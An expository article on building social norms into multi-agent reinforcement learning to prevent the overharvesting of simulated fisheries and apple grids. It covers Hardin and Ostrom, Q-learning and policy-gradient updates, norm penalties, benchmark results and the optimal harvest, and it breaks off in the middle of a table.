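# Building social norms into reinforcement learning to prevent overharvesting of a shared resource

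## Shared resources, social norms and learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. When several agents share a renewable resource, such as a simulated fishery, and each learns only from its own catch, they often overharvest it until it collapses. Researchers have tried to prevent this by building a social norm into what the agents learn. The idea comes from economics, political science and philosophy, where people argued about shared pastures and fishing grounds long before researchers simulated them.

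A common-pool resource is one that many people can use, but whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Fisheries, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation systems are the usual examples. A weather forecast is not a common-pool resource, because any number of people can use it without depleting it. The stock is the amount of the resource present at a given time. If the stock regrows, how much users can take over the years depends on how much they leave behind. Overharvesting means taking more than regrowth replaces when the stock is already at or below the level at which it regrows fastest.

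### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fishers

The best-known argument that users will ruin a shared resource comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but everyone shares the loss from overgrazing, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He gains overall, so he adds the animal. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and they keep adding animals until the pasture fails. The argument is forceful because it doesn't depend on anyone being stupid or malicious.

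Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would help. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which could mean banning an act outright, as with bank robbery, or making it expensive, as meters and fines do for long stays in downtown parking. He also argued that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system at the time, which matters for anyone writing a norm for a fishery. A plainsman who killed a bison only for its tongue did little harm when the herds were vast, but doing the same with a few thousand bison left would be appalling.

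The weak spot in Hardin's argument is its assumption that a commons is "open to all". Many real commons have rules about who may use them and how, and Hardin later said that he should have written about the "unregulated" commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying regulated commons. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, reports that in every known self-organised regime that has lasted for generations, the participants spend resources on monitoring and sanctioning one another. Her research group also coded case studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, while 11 had no organisation. Long-lived regimes tend to share features such as clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, monitors who answer to the users, and graduated sanctions, which start very low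 and rise if the same person keeps breaking the rule.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much communication and sanctions each contribute. Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of eight subjects tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared one whose return depended on everyone's contributions. A group earned the most when it put a total of 36 tokens in the shared investment. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and subjects who could not communicate put in even more. When subjects could pay a fee to fine each other, gross returns rose, but they fined each other so often that the fines and fees substantially reduced net returns. Groups that talked first and then chose their own sanctioning system reached 90 percent of the best possible return after fines were deducted. Sanctions can therefore restrain harvesting and still leave the group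 worse off, which measuring the harvest alone would not show.

These results may not carry over to software. Ostrom explains the human evidence by supposing that many people are "conditional cooperators", who restrain themselves as long as enough others do, and that some are "willing punishers", who will pay to rebuke a free rider. An agent that learns only from its own harvest starts without the norms these people bring into the laboratory, so it is much closer to the purely selfish player of the theory that her evidence undermines.

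### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared standard that classifies behaviour as compliant or as a violation, and a sanction is a penalty an agent incurs for a violation. Ostrom similarly defines social norms as shared understandings about which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden. She counts internal penalties as well as external ones, including guilt when only the violator knows about the violation and shame when others know too.

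On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed, and they would stop if they lost those beliefs. A behaviour can therefore be common without being a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), which sets out this account, gives the example of tooth-brushing: nearly everyone does it in the morning, but not because others do it or expect it. Similarly, ten learning agents that all take two fish a round may have no norm, because each may simply have learned that a third fish is not worth the effort of catching it.

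A norm is harder to distinguish from a law. A legislature can write and change a law, whereas social norms, according to the encyclopedia, grow out of people's interactions and nobody can simply amend them. In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom separate rules, norms and shared strategies, and *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) finds that the main difference between a rule and a norm in that scheme is that a rule has an "or else". By that test, a catch limit with a fixed penalty is a rule. It is still a norm in the wider sense defined above, but a limit that an engineer writes into every agent looks more like legislation than custom.

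For people, at least, the source of a limit can matter as much as its content. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a harvesting game with villagers in Colombia. Players in five villages could talk face to face, while players in five others had an official limit set at the optimal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the official limit harvested more than those who could only talk. Weak enforcement probably explains part of the difference, although the villagers who could only talk had no enforcement at all.

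Economists often write a norm as an extra term in a person's payoff, and this is the step that leads to reinforcement learning. Mankat (2024), in *Norms as a Solution to the Tragedy of the Commons*, distinguishes a personal norm (what someone thinks right), a social norm (how widely people share that view) and a descriptive norm (what people actually do). In his model a person refrains from exploiting the resource when

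np + s(φ, ψ) > c.

Here n is 1 if the person holds the norm and 0 otherwise, p is the guilt that a norm-holder would feel, and s is the disapproval of others, which grows with the share φ of people who hold the norm and the share ψ who refrain. The profit given up by refraining, c, rises with the stock, so temptation is greatest when fish are plentiful. Depending on the values of these terms, everyone exploits, only the norm-holders refrain, or everyone refrains. More than one of these outcomes can be stable at the same stock and φ. This is theory without data, but it suggests that two groups with identical norms may behave quite differently.

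### One learning agent

A single agent fishing a lake observes the state s, here the fish stock, at the start of each round. It chooses an action a, the number of fish to take, and receives a reward r, the catch. The remaining fish then breed (simulations commonly use logistic growth, which is fastest at intermediate stocks), and the next round begins in a new state s′. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes future rewards count for less than present ones by multiplying a reward k rounds ahead by γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, a fish caught a hundred rounds from now counts as much as about 0.37 of a fish caught today.

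Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action: the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each round it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α is a small positive number that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket is the difference between the value calculated from this round and the agent's old estimate. If the old estimate was 10, the agent caught 2 fish, the best estimate in the next state is 8, and γ is 0.9, the calculated value is 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2. With α = 0.1, the estimate then drops from 10 to 9.92. Harm to the stock affects this update only through the next state's estimate of 8. If thinner stocks have lower estimates, the agent values heavy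 fishing less than it would based on the catch alone.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. The policy now depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ, typically the weights of a neural network. In its simplest form the update after round t is

θ ← θ + η Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where η is the step size and Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect from round t. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ, the direction of change that raises the log-probability of the chosen action fastest. Actions that led to large returns therefore become more likely relative to those that led to small ones.

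### Many agents on one stock

The standard model for several agents is a Markov game, in which N agents act in a shared state that changes over time. Each agent i picks an action aᵢ, and the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. Agent i then receives its own reward rᵢ, which in a fishery is its catch. The simplest way to train the group is to have each agent run one of the updates above on its own data and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Agents trained this way are independent learners, and an independent learner with no norm term is an unconstrained learner. Unconstrained learners overharvest for reasons that are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

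One reason agents overharvest, which Hardin identified, is that each bears only part of the future loss. Suppose the stock is low, and a fish left in the water today means three more for the group to catch five rounds later. Ten agents share later catches evenly, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving the fish is worth 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77 fish today, to the group, so the group gains if an agent leaves it. But that agent gives up 1 fish and gets back a tenth of 1.77, about 0.18, so to maximize its own return it takes the fish.

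Discounting can lead even a lone agent to deplete the stock. If γ is lowered to 0.8, a fish left in the lake is worth 3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.98, which is less than the 1 it is worth now, so the agent would take it. The socially optimal policy, the joint harvesting rule that maximises the group's total reward over the stated horizon and discount factor, would take it too. Counting the whole group's loss in each agent's reward therefore changes nothing in this case. The engineer could instead set a higher γ or add a norm that protects the stock regardless of the discounted sums.

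Another problem is that each agent learns while the others change. Agent i's estimates assume that taking aᵢ in state s leads to s′ with some fixed probability. But that probability depends on the other agents' policies, which shift with every update, so agent i's past experience becomes out of date. The resulting errors could in principle make agents too cautious, but in a fishery they tend to discourage restraint. Early in training the others fish more or less at random, and they may catch a fish that one agent spares, so that agent learns that sparing fish does not pay. Once all the agents have learned this, it is true, because the others are likely to catch whatever one agent spares.

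*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) summarizes earlier work as showing that self-interested learners in a group cannot avoid the tragedy without an added mechanism, such as punishment or reputation. That seems too strong as a general claim. If a spared fish yielded five later ones instead of three, and only two agents shared the lake, an agent would get back about 1.48 for each 1 it gave up, so it would benefit from restraint as long as the other agent left the fish alone. Whether the tragedy occurs depends on group size, growth rate, the agents' patience and luck in training, though ten agents with slow growth are unlikely to avoid it.

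### Where a norm can enter

A norm can enter the Q-learning update for agent i in two places:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ − λvᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ], with a′ in C(s′)

The first change lowers the agent's reward when it violates the norm. The violation vᵢ is, for instance, the number of fish taken above a limit, and is zero when the agent complies. The penalty weight λ sets how much a violation lowers the reward used in learning. As with Hardin's parking meter, the agent may still overfish, but it is penalized for doing so. In the example with ten agents and γ = 0.9, a penalty of more than about 0.82 for taking the fish would make leaving it the better choice. If the penalty exists only in the learning signal, it also destroys no fish, unlike the fines that used up the returns of Ostrom's subjects.

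The other change is to the set of allowed actions. C(s′) contains only the harvests that the norm permits at the new stock, and the agent also picks its actual catch from the permitted set. Like the ban on bank robbery, this rules out the forbidden action entirely. An agent restricted to permitted harvests never commits a violation, so adding a penalty would have no effect. Both vᵢ and C depend on the state because, if Hardin was right about the bison, whether a harvest is acceptable depends on how much of the stock remains.

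The remaining place is the gradient, and it exists only for agents that learn by following one. Write g for the policy-gradient step Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ), and h for the direction in which expected violations rise fastest. If g points partly along h, that is if g·h > 0, the designer can remove the offending part before the agent takes the step:

θ ← θ + η [ g − (g·h / h·h) h ]

The method leaves the reward and the available actions unchanged but restricts what the agent can learn from them. To a first approximation, no single update can make violations more common, although an agent that already overfishes may continue to do so.

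A designer can set the standard in advance by calculating a catch limit, a regulator (a separate agent or program that sets the norm and its sanction) can adjust it during training, or the agents can infer it by watching one another. Even an inferred norm has to act on the learner through the reward, the allowed actions or the gradient.

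## Building the simulation and training agents without a norm

To find out whether a norm prevents overharvesting, a researcher first has to see what the same agents do without one. That takes a resource that can run out, agents that learn to harvest it, and a way to score the result. Most researchers represent the resource either as a single number that falls as agents harvest, or as a map where agents walk around and pick apples.

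### A single stock

In the simpler design the state is one number, the stock R. The agents choose how much to take, the program subtracts it, and the remainder regrows by the logistic rule:

ΔR = rR(1 − R/K)

Here r is the growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can hold. A stock of zero stays at zero, and a small stock adds little even though it grows by nearly the full fraction r. A stock near K hardly grows because the bracketed term is close to 0. Growth is greatest when the stock is K/2, where it equals rK/4.

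*Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning* (Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, 2022) uses a simulation of this kind, and its numbers make a convenient running example. Five agents take turns harvesting from a stock with r = 0.3 and K = 50,000. On each turn, an agent takes between 0 and 1,500 units and receives a reward proportional to what it takes. Five turns make up a round, and the stock regrows once after each round. An episode lasts 200 rounds, or 1,000 turns, unless the stock runs out first.

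With these numbers, regrowth is fastest at a stock of 25,000, when it adds 3,750 units. Five agents taking the maximum remove 7,500 units a round, twice as much as the stock can ever replace. Suppose they do this from a starting stock of 20,000 (figures rounded to the nearest unit):

| Round | Stock at the start | Harvest | Stock left | Regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 7,500 | 12,500 | 2,813 |
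| 2 | 15,313 | 7,500 | 7,813 | 1,978 |
| 3 | 9,790 | 7,500 | 2,290 | 656 |
| 4 | 2,946 | 2,946 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth round the first agent takes 1,500 units, the second takes the remaining 1,446, and the other three get nothing. The stock is gone on the 17th of 1,000 turns, after a total harvest of about 25,400 units. If the stock regrew before each round's harvest instead of after it, it would last only until the fifth round, and the agents would take about 31,800 units.

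One agent could not prevent this by holding back. If it took 750 units a turn while the other four took 1,500 each, the stock would still run out in the fourth round. The group would harvest about 1,100 more units in total, but the restrained agent would get at most 3,000. When all five agents took the maximum, each got at least 4,500.

Cheang and colleagues left their agents to discover all this by trial and error. They used A2C, a policy-gradient method in which the agent also learns to estimate how much reward to expect, and uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. All five agents shared one policy, and each episode began with a random stock between 10,000 and 30,000. Without the regulator the experiment was designed to test, the agents quickly depleted the stock at the start of each episode. Early collapse probably also makes restraint harder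 to learn, because an agent whose episode ends on turn 17 never experiences what a healthy stock would have yielded on turn 50.

A resource can also regrow by a constant amount each step instead of logistically. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) modelled a water plant this way in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water, and four agents each control a valve that draws 0.025 units a step when open. At the fastest refill rate tested, 0.1 a step, all four valves can stay open forever. At the slowest, 0.03, four open valves would empty the plant in about eight steps, and the agents have to keep their valves shut 70 percent of the time to avoid that. Pretorius and colleagues measured restraint as the percentage of time an agent kept its valve shut. Fully independent learners showed markedly less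 restraint at a refill rate of 0.03 than at 0.042, although the slower rate requires more. The water model is easy to analyse, but drawing the plant down does not slow its refilling, whereas a fishery is fragile because depleting the stock slows its regrowth.

A simulation with a single stock, however it regrows, has no geography, so agents can't fish out one bay and move on to the next, or guard a bay against others. In Cheang and colleagues' version, the last 1,500 units are also as easy to catch as the first, although real fish usually get harder to find as they become scarce. But a single stock lets the designer calculate exactly how much it can yield, which is much harder when the resource is spread across a map.

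### Apples on a grid

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe a game in which agents move around a two-dimensional grid and earn a reward for each apple they collect. Most later grid-world work on overharvesting derives from this game. On each step, a picked apple may grow back in the same place, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The probability is 0.1 with more than four apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 10 steps on average to return in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly bare one. If agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

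Each agent sees only a window of the map, 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the agent hit cannot collect apples while it is out, and the one firing spends time chasing and aiming. The agents learned independently with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Their discount factor was 0.99.

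Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent on a small map, where it learned a path close to the best possible one and kept the apples growing. They argue that a lone agent can always improve on a strategy that depletes its own resource, but this is true only if the agent is patient enough, as theirs was. The result shows that an agent trained this way could learn restraint when no other agent could take the apples it spared.

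With many agents on a large open map, learning went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, "naïvety". The agents wandered and picked the apples they came across. They soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected nearly as many as it ever would.

The agents then got better at finding apples, but the group did worse. In this "tragedy" phase, they stripped the map of apples about 500 steps into each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random. Each agent had become better at the task it was rewarded for, so improvements in individual skill don't show that a group is managing its resource.

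From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, in a phase called "maturity". The agents had learned that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves. They began using the beam when apples were less scarce too, and total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. The stock now lasted through the whole episode because some agents were always in time-out, not because the agents had become more considerate. With fewer of them harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, agents frequently depleted the apples before the end of the episode.

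This was hardly a norm, because the agents fired at whoever was in the way, whether or not the target had overharvested. Perolat and colleagues measured average returns in groups with different numbers of policies that did and didn't use the beam. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to use it. That outcome was worse for the group, which collected the most when seven agents didn't use the beam.

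The beam also let agents keep others out of a territory. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire it. That agent stayed in a small part of the map, drove the others away and harvested sustainably there. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The agent with the beam collected more than they did. This fits the single-agent result, because an agent that can exclude everyone else is in effect harvesting alone.

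When all twelve agents could fire, the inequality of their returns depended on the map's walls. Perolat and colleagues compared maps whose regions had one entrance, several entrances or no walls. Returns were most unequal where a region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. Keeping most of the group out in this way can preserve part of the resource, but the first agent to learn to do it took most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded on a map with equally rich regions. Where one region had denser apples, which therefore regrew faster, the other agents never caught up.

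In a grid world, unlike in the single-stock design, no short formula gives the largest sustainable harvest, because regrowth depends on where the remaining apples are as well as how many there are. A low harvest is also ambiguous, because the agents may have stripped the map or may just be bad at finding apples. Neither design lets the agents bargain or make agreements, which is how Ostrom's fishers and laboratory subjects achieved much of their restraint.

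### Recent baselines

Apple harvesting is now a standard test. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a fast version in which seven agents share the apples. Apples regrow more slowly than in the 2017 game, so harvests from the two games are not comparable. The probability of regrowth per step is 0.025 with at least three apples nearby, 0.005 with two, and 0.001 with one. A picked apple with a single neighbour therefore takes about 1,000 steps to return on average, as long as an entire episode in Perolat and colleagues' game.

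Guo and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In selfish training each agent received only its own reward, which makes it an unconstrained learner. In common-reward training all of them received the group's total. Between these extremes, agents passed on part of their rewards, so that an apple picked by another agent was worth a quarter, a half or three quarters as much to an agent as one it picked itself. Average returns on three maps were:

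| Map | Selfish | A quarter | A half | Three quarters | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (no inner walls) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed (rooms with one entrance) | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership (rooms with two entrances) | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Agents trained with a common reward got returns about six times as high as selfish agents on the open map and about five times as high on the other maps. The selfish agents' returns barely differed between maps or between repeated runs, probably because the agents picked the apples that were there at the start and very little grew back. At the end of training, selfish agents on the open map left an average of 0.91 apples unpicked, compared with 23.68 for agents with a common reward.

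Training agents to value another agent's apple at a quarter of their own had almost no effect on the open map. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder without walls to divide up the resource. They also mixed agents trained on selfish rewards with agents trained on a common reward. On the open map, a single selfish agent severely cut the others' returns, because it typically took the last apple in a patch. On the closed map, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

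The common-reward score shows what one learning method achieved, which may not be the best the group could do. When every agent receives the group's total reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. In another SocialJax game, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, agents that valued others' rewards half as much as their own scored 1,780, compared with 970 under a common reward. A norm that matches the common-reward score may therefore still fall well short of the socially optimal policy.

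Whether selfish agents recover from the collapse, as they did in 2017, seems to depend on their learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN, though in only one run. Agents that learned with PPO stayed in the tragedy phase under every setting tried, even after prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues suspect this is because PPO learns only from new episodes, which contain only greedy play once every agent is greedy. DQN also learns from stored episodes, some of which date from before the collapse. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated it as the cause.

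*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports a lasting decline. Independent actor-critic agents, which learn by a policy-gradient method like A2C, quickly reached a peak in group reward and then settled at a much lower level. So with the more recent methods, longer training cannot be relied on to stop selfish agents from overharvesting. A norm tested with PPO is therefore compared with a weaker baseline than the same norm tested with DQN, and a large improvement with PPO may come partly from the choice of learner.

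### Measuring a run

Judging how well a group managed its resource takes more than one measure. Total harvest is everything the agents took. Efficiency is the total harvest as a share of the socially optimal harvest. Perolat and colleagues instead use "efficiency" to mean the group's total reward per time step, which is not a percentage.

GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource, uses survival time, survival rate and over-usage as measures. Survival time is the number of rounds before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of repeated runs that last the full length. Over-usage is the share of harvesting actions that exceed a sustainable limit. It ignores how far they exceed it, so taking 751 units against a limit of 750 counts the same as taking 1,500.

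Equality measures how evenly the agents share the harvest. If agent i's total is Rᵢ and there are N agents, then

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. E is 1 when every agent gets the same and falls to 1/N when one agent gets everything.

Perolat and colleagues added two measures, sustainability and peace. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a rush at the beginning scores much less. Because sustainability depends only on timing, a group that steadily collects very little scores as well as one that steadily collects a lot. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. Caftory and colleagues divide this by the number of agents to get a proportion.

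The running example shows how far apart these measures can be. Take a starting stock of 20,000 and three groups: one in which every agent takes 1,500 units a turn, one in which every agent takes 100, and one in which two agents take 1,500 and the other three take nothing. Set the over-usage limit at 750 units a turn, and use Cheang and colleagues' benchmark of 750,000 units (3,750 in each of 200 rounds) as a rough optimum:

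| Measure | All take 1,500 | All take 100 | Two take 1,500, three take nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest | 25,400 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Efficiency | 3.4% | 13% | 80% |
| Rounds completed | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Over-usage | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Equality | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The group that ruined its fishery shared the harvest almost equally, because its members all ran out of fish at the same time. The most productive group shared its harvest far less equally than any other. The timid group looks perfect if judged only by survival and over-usage, but it left most of the possible harvest uncaught. Survival also depends on the starting stock. Two agents taking 1,500 each can continue indefinitely from 20,000 but will eventually exhaust any starting stock below about 16,800. If the starting stock were random between 10,000 and 30,000, as in Cheang and colleagues' training, they would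 survive in about 66 percent of runs.

Among trained agents, too, higher returns can come with more inequality. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) adapted the SocialJax harvest game so that two of four agents started near the apples and two farther away. Selfish agents earned low but fairly equal returns, with a Gini coefficient of 0.136. Training on the collective reward raised returns, but it also raised the Gini coefficient to 0.182 because the agents that started closer collected more.

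The number of apples left on the map can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues trained some agents with an altruistic reward term that penalised them unless the reward went to others. On the open map, these agents left 37.67 apples and had a return of only about 255, while agents with a common reward left 23.68 apples and had a return of 420. The altruistic agents sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them.

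## Computing the socially optimal harvest and writing it as a norm

A norm against overharvesting needs a limit, and the obvious choice is the amount each agent would take if the group managed the resource optimally. For a single stock that grows logistically, a designer can calculate this amount before training any agents.

### The maximum sustainable yield

Suppose the agents leave s units in the lake after a round's harvest. Regrowth then adds

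g(s) = rs(1 − s/K)

The slope of this curve is r(1 − 2s/K), which is positive when s is below K/2 and negative when s is above it. Growth therefore peaks at s = K/2, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per round that regrowth can replace indefinitely. In the running example it is 3,750 units a round, or 750 for each of the five agents. The agents harvest before the stock regrows, so at this yield the lake starts each round with 28,750 units, drops to 25,000 after fishing, and regrows to 28,750. Over 200 rounds the harvest totals 750,000 units, which is Cheang and colleagues' benchmark.

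The true optimum is slightly different, because episodes start with 10,000 to 30,000 units and fish left in the lake after round 200 are worth nothing. A planner who controls all five agents, knows when the episode ends and starts with 20,000 units would stop all fishing for two rounds, take 2,338 units in the third, and then take 3,750 a round until the last six rounds. In those rounds the agents would empty the lake, about as fast as the cap of 1,500 units a turn allows. The total harvest would be about 762,000 units, compared with about 749,000 from a start of 10,000 and 772,000 from a start of 30,000.

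The benchmark is therefore within 3 percent of the optimum, which is close enough for most comparisons. But a group can score slightly above 100 percent of the benchmark, for example by fishing out the lake just before the episode ends. This raises the total harvest, but it would count as overharvesting under any norm that doesn't depend on the end date.

The maximum sustainable yield is also the wrong target when fishing costs money. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, explain that profit peaks at a lower fishing effort than yield does, because the last boats needed to reach the maximum yield add more cost than revenue. The agents in the running example pay nothing to fish, so their profit and yield peak at the same effort.

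### The planner's problem

When future harvests count for less than present ones, the planner has to weigh each fish caught now against the fish it would become. The Bellman equation expresses this choice:

V(R) = max [ H + δV(R′) ], where R′ = s + rs(1 − s/K) and s = R − H

V(R) is the largest discounted total the group can harvest starting from a stock of R. The maximum runs over every harvest H from 0 to R, and δ is the discount factor per round. The equation resembles the target in Q-learning, but here one decision-maker sets the whole group's harvest and knows exactly how the stock regrows.

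Its solution for a fishery with no end date comes from asking whether to leave one more fish. Leaving it costs one fish now. It makes the next round's stock larger by 1 + r(1 − 2s/K) fish, which are worth δ times as much today. If that product is more than 1, the planner should leave more fish, and if it is less than 1, the planner should take more. The best stock to leave, s*, is where the two sides balance:

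δ[1 + r(1 − 2s*/K)] = 1

Rearranging gives

s* = (K/2)(1 − (1/δ − 1)/r)

Escapement is the fisheries term for the stock left after fishing. *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (Sethi, Costello and colleagues, 2004) describes the policy of keeping escapement at s* as "bang-bang". If the stock is below s*, the manager closes the fishery until it recovers, and if the stock is above s*, the quota is the whole difference between the two. A cap on catches, like the 7,500 units a round in the running example, only means that a very large surplus takes more than one round to remove.

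Reed showed in 1979 that leaving a constant stock remains optimal when growth varies randomly, provided the manager knows the current stock, but real managers often know it only to within 50 percent. Sethi and colleagues added errors in measuring the stock and in carrying out the quota, and solved the Bellman equation numerically on a grid of 200 measured stocks. When measurement was poor, the best stock to leave rose with the measured stock. The optimal policy earned 42 percent more profit than the best constant-escapement policy and had a 56 percent lower risk of extinction.

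*Mdptoolbox Allen Model* (2015), a worked computer example, gives the same balance condition, with the caveat that it can fail for species whose numbers shrink by themselves below a threshold. For such a species, a designer would have to solve the Bellman equation numerically. The running example uses logistic growth, which has no such threshold, and its agents can read the stock exactly, so the formula applies.

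### When a planner would deplete the stock

With no discounting, δ is 1 and the formula returns K/2. Lower values of δ lead to smaller stocks:

| Discount factor per round (δ) | Equivalent per turn | Stock left after harvest | Sustained harvest per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| 0.95 | 0.990 | 20,614 | 3,635 |
| 0.90 | 0.979 | 15,741 | 3,236 |
| 0.80 | 0.956 | 4,167 | 1,146 |
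| 0.75 | 0.944 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0.95 the planner keeps about 20,600 units and gives up only 3 percent of the maximum sustainable yield. If δ is below 1/(1 + r), or about 0.77, the best plan is to empty the lake. The stock grows by at most 30 percent a round, even when it is tiny, so a fish left in the lake becomes at most 1.3 fish next round, which are worth less than one fish now. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) states more generally that depletion is collectively optimal if the growth rate of a vanishingly small stock is below the rate at which people discount the future.

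The second column of the table matters because a learning agent usually discounts every turn, and the running example has five turns in a round. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn therefore amounts to 0.77 per round. A planner with that discount factor would leave only about 640 units in a lake that can hold 50,000. An experimenter who changed γ from 0.99 to 0.95 and saw the stock collapse might blame the agents' selfishness, even though a perfectly cooperative group would also have fished the stock down.

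Some depletion therefore results from impatience rather than a failure to cooperate. Li and colleagues note that even the sole owner of a real fishery may rationally sell off the whole stock if other investments grow faster than the fish. To separate the two causes, an experimenter can compare the trained group with a planner who has the same discount factor. If δ is 0.95 and five agents empty the lake in four rounds, impatience doesn't explain the depletion, because an equally impatient planner would have kept about 20,600 units. Dasgupta and colleagues found that when harvesting is cheap relative to the number of harvesters, people acting separately exhaust the resource in finite time even though they are patient enough to want it preserved.

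A designer may still want to protect the stock more than the agents' discount factor justifies, for instance because the lake is supposed to outlast the episode. The designer can do this by calculating the norm with δ = 1 and training the agents with a lower γ. The norm then requires more restraint than would maximise the agents' own discounted total, even if they cooperated perfectly.

### Writing the rule down

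The optimal stock is a target for the whole group, so individual agents can't comply with it until the designer specifies what each may do. The designer can write this as a rule in ADICO, Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions. ADICO splits a rule into attributes (whom it covers), a deontic (may, must or must not), an aim (the action), conditions (when or where it applies) and an "or else" (the sanction).

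Cheang and colleagues wrote their harvest limit in this form: all participants must not consume the resource when their consumption would exceed a limit l, or else they pay a fine. A regulator can reset the limit and the size of the fine, but the participants, the prohibition and the prohibited action never change. Each agent observes the current limit and the stock. Everything in the norm except the fine translates directly into a test that a program can run on every action. The amount by which an agent fails the test is the violation v, to which a penalty would apply.

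Storing the parts separately also lets a simulation change one without rewriting the rest. Li and colleagues describe models in which agents propose such changes themselves, such as changing "may" to "must not", and vote on them based on past results. Some of these groups develop quotas or harvesting rotations that nobody programmed. Their rules become less stable when random variation in the resource hides the benefit of obeying them.

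Designers have used or could use several kinds of condition:

| Form of norm | An agent violates it by | The program must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | taking more than 750 units a turn | the agent's catch |
| Share of the stock | taking more than 2.6% of the stock at the start of the round | the catch and the stock |
| Minimum stock | taking more than a fifth of whatever exceeds 25,000 | the catch and the stock |
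| Neighbouring apples | picking an apple with fewer than three others nearby | the squares around the apple |
| Private areas | picking an apple in another agent's area | the agent's position and the boundaries |

The most direct way to turn the optimum into a norm is to set a fixed quota. *CPNorm* (Meyer, 2017), a simulation of a community that shares groundwater, assumes that the community has already identified the optimal extraction level and adopted it as a social norm. People who extract more meet with disapproval, which grows with the size of the violation and the level of cooperation in the community. However, a quota that is optimal at one stock level can be ruinous at another.

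### A quota and a share from the same starting stock

At a stock of 28,750 units, 750 units per agent and 2.6 percent of the stock per agent are the same limit (the exact share is 750/28,750, or 2.609 percent). They come apart as soon as the stock is lower. Suppose that the stock starts at 20,000 and every agent takes exactly what its norm allows:

| Round | Stock under the quota | Catch per agent | Stock under the share | Catch per agent |
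|---|---|---|---|---|
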